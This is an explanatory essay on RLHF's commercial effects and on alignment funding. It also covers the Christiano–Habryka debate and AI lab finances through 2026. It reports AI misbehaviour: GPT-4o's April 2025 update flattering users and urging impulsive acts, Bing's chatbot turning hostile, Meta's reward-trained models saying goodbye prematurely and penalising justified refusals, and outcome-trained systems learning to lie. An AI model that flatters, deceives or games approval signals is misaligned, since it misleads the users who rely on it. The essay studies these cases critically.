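Academic tests showed less improvement. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared text-davinci-002 with the newer text-davinci-003 on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language-understanding task. They judged the models about equal on most tasks and the newer one worse on two, and concluded that RLHF mainly made answers more humanlike. Small differences mean little, because they tested text-davinci-002 on at most 1,000 items per dataset and text-davinci-003 on all of them. Together, the two sets of results suggest that RLHF made the model easier to use without making it know more. Ease of use mattered a lot to customers who did not want to write elaborate prompts.

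The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could understate or overstate what RLHF adds. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, corrects an earlier post that had blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's odd habits. In a discussion of the correction, a commenter passed on Jan Leike's answer about where the top-rated outputs used to train text-davinci-002 came from: "A mix of previously trained models." If some of those models had undergone RLHF, text-davinci-002 gained part of the benefit by learning from their outputs, and the comparison understates what RLHF adds. But OpenAI also warned that its models could differ in their training data, so some of text-davinci-003's improvement may have come from better data. Sales can't isolate the effect of RLHF either, because ChatGPT appeared within days of text-davinci-003 and changed the market for both models.

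Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a more dramatic case but a weaker comparison. Soon after its release in February 2023, it became hostile in some long conversations, and Microsoft limited their length. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4 on sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF. They noted that the chatbot often repeated itself, that Microsoft had had little time, and that a Microsoft engineer describing the safety work had mentioned fine-tuning and filters but not reinforcement learning. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the model without more training.

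Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, but this does not confirm the guess about RLHF. In March 2023 a Microsoft manager mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" when describing an update, which leaves open how the original version was trained. The manager had earlier blamed the hostile replies on a fault that made the model lose track of who had said what. Bing's chatbot also differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model and its access to live search results, including news coverage of its own behavior. Even if the observers were right, the episode would show only that hurried supervised fine-tuning can produce a bad product. A team with more time and better training dialogues might have done much better.

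### Human feedback in later training

Supervised fine-tuning is still the usual first stage of post-training, as it was for InstructGPT. But the RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* notes that many specialized models have had a strong impact using this stage alone, sometimes with only 1,000 to 10,000 good examples. A company that needs a model for one narrow job may therefore gain little from RLHF.

The training stages of a general assistant are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes updating ChatGPT by fine-tuning a pretrained model on ideal answers from people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning with many reward signals. These signals covered correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. An existing model that supplies ideal answers may have learned from human preferences, so removing the reinforcement learning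 stage would not necessarily remove the influence of RLHF. The 2022 experiments remain useful for judging what OpenAI gained when it launched ChatGPT, but they cannot show how much human feedback adds to an assistant trained this way.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI wrote that account because an update to GPT-4o, one of the models it offered in ChatGPT, had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated version, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

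The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this signal and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the original reward puts a candid answer 0.4 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15 points. With any one or two of the changes, the candid answer still scores higher, so testing each change separately would not have caught the problem. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 points, and training then makes flattery more likely.

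Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and A/B tests, in which the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they mostly complained about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the process.

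OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, despite a few experts' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The episode fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only what one can measure. It also shows that funding alignment research is not enough to change a product. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance, but the people deciding on the launch had no result from that work that could have stopped it. Managers who cared only about users might have trusted the same A/B tests. The post-mortem cannot show that investors or sales targets caused the decision, because it gives no figures for those tests and does not disclose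 whether revenue was discussed.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception and personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. These commitments address the gap in the process fairly directly. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This promise is less reassuring. It might discourage empty flattery, which people tire of, but a user can stay satisfied for a long time with an assistant that confirms a false belief.

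### Training on users' affection

A trial at Meta shows more precisely what happens when a company gives user approval more weight. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of this reward, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

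| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so optimizing for hearts led the model to say goodbye. The most heavily optimized version sometimes did this turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both optimized versions were more cheerful than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

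Han and colleagues write that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score and a fall in safety scores. The Love reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal, and it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The researchers favored the middle version as a reasonable compromise.

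Users also gave hearts to only about one message in 1,000, so the 28% gain means roughly 280 more hearts per million messages. Meta chose them partly because they correlated with retention, which is more valuable. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already enjoy a chatbot probably both send more hearts and come back more often. The trial measured hearts and did not establish that the friendlier models kept more users. A chatbot that cuts conversations short could well lose some.

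Still, the reward model can help a company predict how users will react to a release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would please users less, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They also name retention as a possible signal for future training. Training on retention would tie the model's behavior much more closely to the company's revenue than training on the judgments of InstructGPT's contractors did.

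### What approval leaves out

A preference rating records which answer a person liked better on reading it. The contractor who ranks two answers for OpenAI does not pay for either and will not find out whether the advice worked, so ratings can mislead a company even about what will sell. For example, a rater may like the extra detail in a 42-word summary when a customer needs only one short line.

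For alignment, the larger gap is between what people approve of and what they say they want. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people claim to value accuracy and honesty in an AI system but reward agreement in the moment, especially when a correction threatens their identity or status. Hiring professional raters does not solve this. When a task exceeds their expertise, they judge answers by fluency, confidence and length, which trains the model to sound competent.

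Kazeev and Phan would rather judge a business plan by whether the business survives and medical advice by how patients fare. But they see that a system trained only on outcomes would learn to lie whenever lying helped, for example by overstating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They therefore want to require honesty no matter how much lying would improve the results. Outcomes also take longer to observe than user ratings. A user can press a thumbs-up button within seconds, while a business may take years to fail, so a company that updates its assistant every few months has a strong practical reason to keep using the button.

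## Investment after ChatGPT and the dispute over RLHF's part in it

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial product and its researchers were still using human feedback to make GPT-2 write happier stories. Microsoft invested again in 2021. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, it announced a third investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. Microsoft was therefore willing to back OpenAI before RLHF had earned any money, but its reported investment after ChatGPT was about ten times its first. In the week of the January announcement, Christiano and one of his critics began arguing in public over how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF.

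### The financial record

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, its second full month. About 13 million people visited it each day, more than twice as many as in December. The analysts could not recall a consumer application that had grown faster in their 20 years of following the internet.

Large revenue took longer, especially at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $4.6 billion in 2025, 1,088% more than in 2024. That implies only about $0.39 billion for 2024, the second year after ChatGPT's release.

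Press reports often give a run rate instead, which multiplies a recent month's revenue up to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, almost double its revenue for that year, because sales were rising so fast. The consultancy also warns that Anthropic reports revenue gross, which makes it look larger beside labs that report it net. Some figures are inconsistent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) says the run rate had roughly doubled since the end of 2025, which implies about $20 billion then. But Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a net run rate of $50 billion at the end of September 2026, up 77% in a year, which implies about $28 billion in September 2025, more than the figure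 for three months later. The two growth figures probably use different definitions.

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, so it doesn't measure how much money investors have put into the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in December 2025. Less than six months later, investors valued it at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March. Anthropic's own accounts are more reliable than these valuations, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the latest quarter's results from its amended prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)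 covers the listing that followed.

| Date | Company | Event or figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion from Microsoft | Microsoft |
| January 2023 | OpenAI | New Microsoft investment, reportedly $10 billion; ChatGPT has about 100 million monthly users | Press reports; UBS |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Valuation of $157 billion | OpenAI |
| Full year 2024 | Anthropic | Revenue of about $0.39 billion | Nolan |
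| March 2025 | OpenAI | Valuation of $300 billion | OpenAI |
| Full year 2025 | Anthropic | Revenue of $4.6 billion | Nolan |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Run rate of about $20 billion | PYMNTS |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Valuation of $183 billion; run rate of $9 billion | Fortune; Futurum Group |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Raises $122 billion, partly from Microsoft; valuation of $852 billion | Deutscher; Slashdot |
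| May 2026 | Anthropic | Raises $65 billion; valuation of $965 billion; run rate of $47 billion | Fiegerman; Futurum Group |
| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | Revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier | Rijo |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Net run rate of $50 billion | Deutscher |
| November 6, 2026 | OpenAI | Reportedly raises $11 billion; valuation of $1.25 trillion | Deutscher |
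| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic | Lists on Nasdaq and raises $81.3 billion | CBS News |

Anthropic's share sale was the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. Investors bought about 980 million shares at $83 each. The price rose as high as $114.99 during the day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives a closing price of just over $97. The peak valuation implies at least 17.4 billion shares, so the sale covered less than 6% of the company. At the offer price, the company was worth at least $1.4 trillion. Before the listing, reported hopes for its valuation had ranged from about $1 trillion, suggested by one shareholder, to more than $2 trillion.

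The amount a company raises is also a poor guide to how much it spends on research. The offering on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) included shares sold by existing holders, who keep the proceeds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. Net losses are no better a guide to spending. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of only $0.7 billion. Mowshowitz attributes most of the difference to an accounting charge on notes that became more expensive as the company's value rose.

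### From chat subscriptions to automated research

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023 for $20 a month. Growth in 2025 and 2026 came mainly from selling to businesses, and particularly from coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. Nolan reports that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code brought in users so suddenly that the company ran short of computing power. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers. In the year to September 2026, about 250 customers each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic.

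OpenAI followed the same pattern somewhat later. In November 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said that growth had slowed in the first half of the year and picked up after the June release of GPT-5.6 Sol, with help from coding tools and the office application ChatGPT Work. Sales to businesses more than doubled in a year.

Most of the money these companies have promised to spend is for computing. Nolan put Anthropic's future commitments at $518 billion in September. They had reached about $895 billion over roughly two decades by the amended prospectus of November 2. OpenAI reportedly had more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centers in July. The companies can use computing power to serve customers or train new models, so these sums do not show how much will go to research.

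Anthropic has been fairly open about the research it hopes to do. *When AI builds itself* divides the company's use of AI in its own work into periods: chatbots from 2023 to 2025, coding agents from 2025 to 2026, and now agents that hand hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, "closing the loop", AI would build and train its own successors. Mowshowitz calls this the core business plan in the prospectus and writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

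In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On November 10 the company stated that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the earlier filing, describes how Anthropic told investors that AI might improve its models faster than the company could develop and test safeguards, and that it had failed in the past to notice a large acceleration promptly. Anthropic also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without meaningful human supervision, even if that became possible. A company that wanted only to advertise had little reason to admit that it had been slow to notice an acceleration in its own laboratory, though the report points out that a skeptic could read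 all this as advertising, since a prospectus has to sell shares as well as disclose risks.

Christiano argued in 2023 that RLHF added little to the abilities that make AI dangerous and mattered only indirectly, by making AI more useful. By 2026, revenue from useful AI was paying for attempts to automate AI research, which makes the dispute over RLHF more important than it seemed when the product was a chatbot.

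### What the figures leave open

RLHF's effect on investment is the difference between what was invested and what would have been invested without RLHF, and only the first amount is on record.

Much else changed at the same time as the training method. ChatGPT's underlying model was considerably stronger than the original GPT-3, and OpenAI offered it free on a public web page instead of through a service for developers. Chips were getting better, and investors were buying into chip companies because they expected demand from AI. Investment was also rising before ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano pointed to startups that had raised money at billion-dollar valuations and to language-model applications that already made hundreds of millions of dollars.

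InstructGPT is the best evidence that RLHF alone was not enough for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for developers in January 2022, and nothing like ChatGPT's growth followed for ten months. But the free chat page might also have failed without RLHF. A commenter on Christiano's essay illustrated the difficulty of dividing credit with two founders who would each have failed without the other. Each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company, so the effects add up to two companies when only one exists. If RLHF and the free chat page were both indispensable, the counterfactual effect of each would likewise be all of ChatGPT's success.

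The figures for 2026 are even harder to attribute to RLHF. Programs can check code, so training a coding agent depends less on human preferences than training a chatbot does. Some of the money also returns to investors as sales, because Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power.

### The argument over ChatGPT's success

The dispute began with Christiano's claim, in a January 2023 essay, that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitating good answers worked nearly as well and that cruder methods could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought other people would certainly have built it by then. He also expected alignment researchers to contribute only a small part of general AI progress, because they were few and were not trying to speed it up.

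Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, replied that he was "very confused" to read this so soon after ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano answering that, if so, more people interested in capabilities would already be working on RLHF.

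Christiano gave more weight to the product. Ordinary users could talk to ChatGPT directly, and it was much easier to access than earlier models. It went viral because people had not realized how good language models had become. Christiano thought a version trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the gap between what models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed anyway, probably with GPT-4.

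In the comparison of OpenAI's two davinci models, RLHF had a modest advantage in average quality, which supports Christiano. But average quality may be the wrong measure. One commenter suggested that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF differ less in the quality of their good answers than in how often they produce terrible ones, and a large company will decide whether to release a chatbot largely on the terrible ones. Habryka similarly argued that supervised training would have given OpenAI less control over controversial output, which he saw as the main problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the main problem was that their underlying models were far weaker.

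They also disagreed about who else would have built RLHF. Habryka noted that no other lab focused on capabilities had an RLHF pipeline, excluding Anthropic because many of the same people worked there. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3, would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced. Schulman was concerned about safety, and Habryka thought he might have stayed away from it if colleagues had told him forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

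Habryka said that RLHF teams without ties to Christiano would be better evidence. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But Irving, Christiano's former colleague, was one of its senior researchers, so Sparrow is not the independent case that Habryka wanted. Christiano's prediction is still quite plausible. The published papers explained the method, and other companies adopted it quickly once ChatGPT had shown that it could make money. Without that demonstration, they might have taken a few months or several years longer, and the dispute depends heavily on the length of that delay.

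### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable and asked how much total investment in AI Habryka was assuming. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, most of it inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and the $10 billion credited to ChatGPT would be 8% to 20% of that. Habryka would not have found even a 40% share completely crazy.

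An extra $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5% in the total. When Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he would probably agree. He estimated that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year.

A simple formula helps to show how a percentage becomes a length of time. Suppose investment grows at a yearly rate g, and ChatGPT raised it permanently by a fraction x. Investment then reaches each level earlier by

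weeks gained = 52 × ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g)

If investment grows by 50% a year, an increase of 2% gains about 2.5 weeks and an increase of 5% gains about 6 weeks. If investment doubles every year, the gains fall to about 1.5 and 3.7 weeks, because the industry would have reached the higher level sooner anyway. Christiano's figures are lower than most of these. That makes sense if progress also depends on skilled people, whom money cannot supply quickly, and if each additional dollar achieves less than the last.

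Habryka thought Christiano was treating all AI money as equally important. Most AI investment paid for applications, but Habryka expected a good part of the money that followed ChatGPT to go directly toward general intelligence, so he counted each of these dollars as three to five ordinary ones. Multiplying 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was higher, at 8 to 16 weeks, because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and he expected new investment to attract more. Christiano estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at 1 to 4 weeks.

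All these figures are for ChatGPT. A figure for RLHF also requires an estimate of how much of ChatGPT's effect depended on RLHF. Habryka said at least half. Christiano gave no percentage, but his view that supervised training would have had a very similar effect suggests a small share, perhaps a tenth.

| Assumptions | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| All of ChatGPT's effect, no multiplier | 1–2 weeks |
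| All of ChatGPT's effect, multiplier of 3–5 | 3–10 weeks |
| RLHF responsible for half, multiplier of 3–5 | 1.5–5 weeks |
| RLHF responsible for a tenth, multiplier of 3–5 | 2–7 days |
| RLHF responsible for a tenth, no multiplier | About 1 day |

The size of total AI investment affects the answer least, though the two spent much of their discussion on it. Habryka's range for it changes the answer by a factor of 2.5. Another commenter thought his total was much too high and estimated that the largest companies could usefully spend only about $50 billion in 2023. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups would make the total $150 billion and raise ChatGPT's share to just under 7%, not far above his upper figure. The multiplier changes the answer by up to a factor of five. RLHF's share of ChatGPT's success can change the answer most, since that share could be anywhere from nearly nothing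 to nearly all.

The chance that somebody else would have built RLHF reduces the figures further. If a rival would have released an equally successful assistant a year later, RLHF only brought the investment forward by a year. By Christiano's estimate, that amounts to less than a week, or less than three to five weeks with Habryka's multiplier.

Christiano later added a footnote with what he called a wild guess about his own part. He thought all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These two figures agree, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days. He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. His estimate of the speedup falls within the table's range, but it measures something different because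 it also includes his work on training language models. He thought the strongest argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned that work, not RLHF.

Christiano also withdrew part of his first objection. He had complained that Habryka's way of assigning credit would produce effects that together far exceed the total variation in investment. He then noted that this is possible because the variances of independent effects add up, not their sizes. A hundred independent influences of about $10 billion each produce a typical swing of only $100 billion, since some push investment up while others push it down.

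### Does delay store up faster progress?

Christiano argued that even if RLHF sped up AI, the world would have gained little from a delay. Without RLHF, people would have gone on underestimating language models while the models kept improving. When investors noticed, change would have been faster and more abrupt. AI researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. Christiano also thought that slower spending now would mean faster growth later from a lower starting point. He would rather see the decisive training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump. He thought these effects would "claw back" most of the benefit of a delay.

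ChatGPT is a good example of an overhang in public opinion. Developers had been using similar models for months, but most people noticed only when the chat page appeared. The overhang argument is less convincing for data centers, because investors who start a year late cannot quickly put up several years' worth of buildings and power lines. Anthropic's accounts show that catching up is possible but expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multiyear contracts, and this was a main reason for its operating loss. A delay in building data centers would therefore probably not disappear completely.

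One commenter objected that during a delay the world could decide not to hurry at all, and doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment easier, because reckless developers would have it too. Christiano preferred earlier, steadier progress because he expected researchers to do the great majority of useful safety work once they had systems close to being dangerous. That assumes they will have time to study those systems. The assumption looks less certain than it did in 2023, because Anthropic has warned that its models might improve faster than its safeguards.

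Another critic argued that if other people would have built RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers had achieved nothing, and if not, they had done harm by increasing capabilities. The reply was that most science and engineering matters mainly because it makes things happen sooner, and that the harm had to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but it applies to the commercial effects as well. If RLHF was valuable because alignment researchers got it early, then attracting investment early was harmful, even if the same money would have arrived later.

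### The charge of capabilities capture

Stephen Casper and his co-authors on the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems made a different criticism. They said the method had undergone "capabilities capture", meaning that a technique from alignment research had come to serve mainly to make AI more capable and useful. This could be true even if RLHF brought in no extra investment.

Some people who thought critics exaggerated RLHF's effect on the AI race still accepted that its role had changed. One alignment researcher, who blamed the race on ChatGPT's interface, wrote that a new paper making RLHF twice as data-efficient would count as capabilities work. Christiano wanted researchers who improved RLHF to show that their work addressed an important failure, such as a model not telling users something it knew, or human judges being unable to recognize the right answer.

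Capture in a stronger sense would mean that commercial uses had displaced this kind of work. The exchange contains some indirect evidence about how that might happen. Christiano had expected experiments on debate and on breaking tasks into parts to become interesting with fairly small language models, but they needed models roughly a hundred times as large as he had expected. He considered this the best argument that his early work had made little difference, since researchers could have waited and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale. RLHF improved ordinary assistants immediately, so product teams could use it during the several years when the more ambitious safety uses were not yet ready. Most of the work on RLHF could therefore become product work without any interference from investors.

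Some critics also thought that RLHF hid problems by removing only the behavior that looked bad, which might give developers a false sense of security. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF to study them, or use a weak judge and check the results with a stronger one. He saw no reason to think that developers without RLHF would look for deeper solutions, since they would probably try other superficial fixes or adopt RLHF later. His reply is a good answer to the claim that RLHF makes the research impossible, but it is weaker on companies' incentives, because a company that can already sell a model fixed with RLHF has less reason to pay for that research.

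### The 2023 expectations and what followed

Habryka was right that ChatGPT would be enormously successful. After reading the UBS estimate, he raised his figure for its effect by 50%, to about $15 billion. He was also right to expect more competition. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its present owner, SpaceX, went public in June 2026. Also in 2026, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Habryka applied a multiplier of three to five because he expected the new money to go more directly toward general intelligence. That reason looks stronger now that Anthropic tells shareholders its business depends on automating AI research, but this supports only the direction of his adjustment, not its size or RLHF's share of the credit.

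Habryka's $10 billion was an estimate of ChatGPT's contribution to investment in 2023, so the amounts in the 2026 record do not show that it was too low, even though Anthropic alone raised eight times as much on a single day. The same acceleration also adds more dollars as the industry grows. If yearly investment is $200 billion and growing by 50% a year, reaching each level of investment a month earlier adds about $7 billion a year. At $500 billion, it adds about $17 billion. Christiano's suggestion to ask how much money moved forward, and by how long, avoids this problem.

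Christiano expected RLHF to become more important and other labs to adopt it, and they did. This fits his view that the method was easy to replace, but it would also have happened if ChatGPT had shown everyone how valuable RLHF was. His expectation about GPT-4 provides a rougher check. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have made the public aware of what AI could do anyway, ChatGPT brought that awareness forward by about 15 weeks and sped up AI progress by less than that. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF and sold access to it through ChatGPT, so its release does not show what would have happened without RLHF or ChatGPT.

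The move to coding agents supports Christiano's broader belief that fundamentals matter more than single products. Anthropic's revenue was still small two years after ChatGPT, then grew almost twelvefold in a year once its models could do programming work that companies would pay for. Stronger models would probably have created that market eventually, whichever company released the first popular chatbot. But Anthropic and OpenAI needed money to train those models, and they raised some of it from investors whom ChatGPT had impressed. RLHF may therefore have contributed to the coding boom through the funding it helped attract, even if it mattered much less to coding agents themselves than to ChatGPT.

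## Who pays for alignment research

If product sales pay for alignment research, the labs should be among its main funders. In 2023 they probably paid for about a quarter of it. Stephen McAleese added up the grants in the main AI safety funds' databases and estimated the rest of the spending. He found that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly gave away Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, spent about $30 million. He estimated that safety work at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, cost $32 million in total. Universities and smaller funds added perhaps $15 million.

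Charitable funding has grown several times over since then, and outsiders can follow it fairly well because many funders publish their grants. Lab spending is much harder to estimate.

### What the labs spend

Labs mostly don't disclose their alignment budgets, so outsiders start from headcount. McAleese guessed how many people worked on safety at each company (10 to 40 at Anthropic, 5 to 20 each at OpenAI and DeepMind), multiplied by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. McAleese based the doubling on the tax returns of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. Using either ratio would have been defensible and would have changed the estimate from $32 million to $26 million or $53 million. The headcount guesses were also uncertain, with the top of each range four times the bottom.

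Computing is a bigger problem. The two nonprofits did not train frontier models, but a lab's alignment team may need to train and test many versions of one. A better estimate would have two parts:

alignment spending = (staff × cost per person) + (alignment's share of compute × compute bill)

Suppose Anthropic employs 300 alignment researchers at $1 million each, or $300 million a year. (The headcount and the cost per researcher are invented.) Its accounts show that it spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter of 2026, or $20 billion at a yearly rate. If 1% of that went to alignment research, the total, including researchers, would be $500 million a year. At 8%, it would be $1.9 billion. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a percentage that outsiders don't know.

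They also don't know whether a lab would count work like InstructGPT. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because this work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. That reason applies to research like the hypothetical project A, but not to research that does nothing for sales.

Labs may overstate or understate their safety spending, since they have reason to play it up to regulators and recruits and to play it down to investors. Mowshowitz, for instance, thought that Anthropic's prospectus understated how willing the company was to pay real costs for safety.

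### Charities and governments

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is still by far the largest charitable funder in the field, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, last updated on November 1. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

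| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that does not seek donations |
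| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Various |

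These figures total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one fund gives to another. Coefficient's figure for 2025 is nearly nine times what McAleese found for 2023, though the two counts use different categories.

The total for alignment research alone must be much lower, because AI safety giving also pays for policy work, training programs and media. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation's program includes defenses against biological and cyber attacks. By November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June as nearly final. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. The closest figure to a research budget is the $351 million that Coefficient says it committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the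 field. Coefficient's public database understates its giving, since it omits a $160 million grant to Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems.

The long list of funders also makes the money look less concentrated than it is. Moskovitz provides most of Coefficient's budget. He also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and part of the first round at Lightcone Commons, the new grantmaking platform run by Oliver Habryka's organization. An alignment group with grants from all three still depends heavily on one fortune. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a somewhat more varied mix. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that planned to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers, named as funders Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences,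 a Washington research center and a fund backed by the labs' industry association. It argues that having several funders protects its independence, which is probably true unless they would all leave for the same reason.

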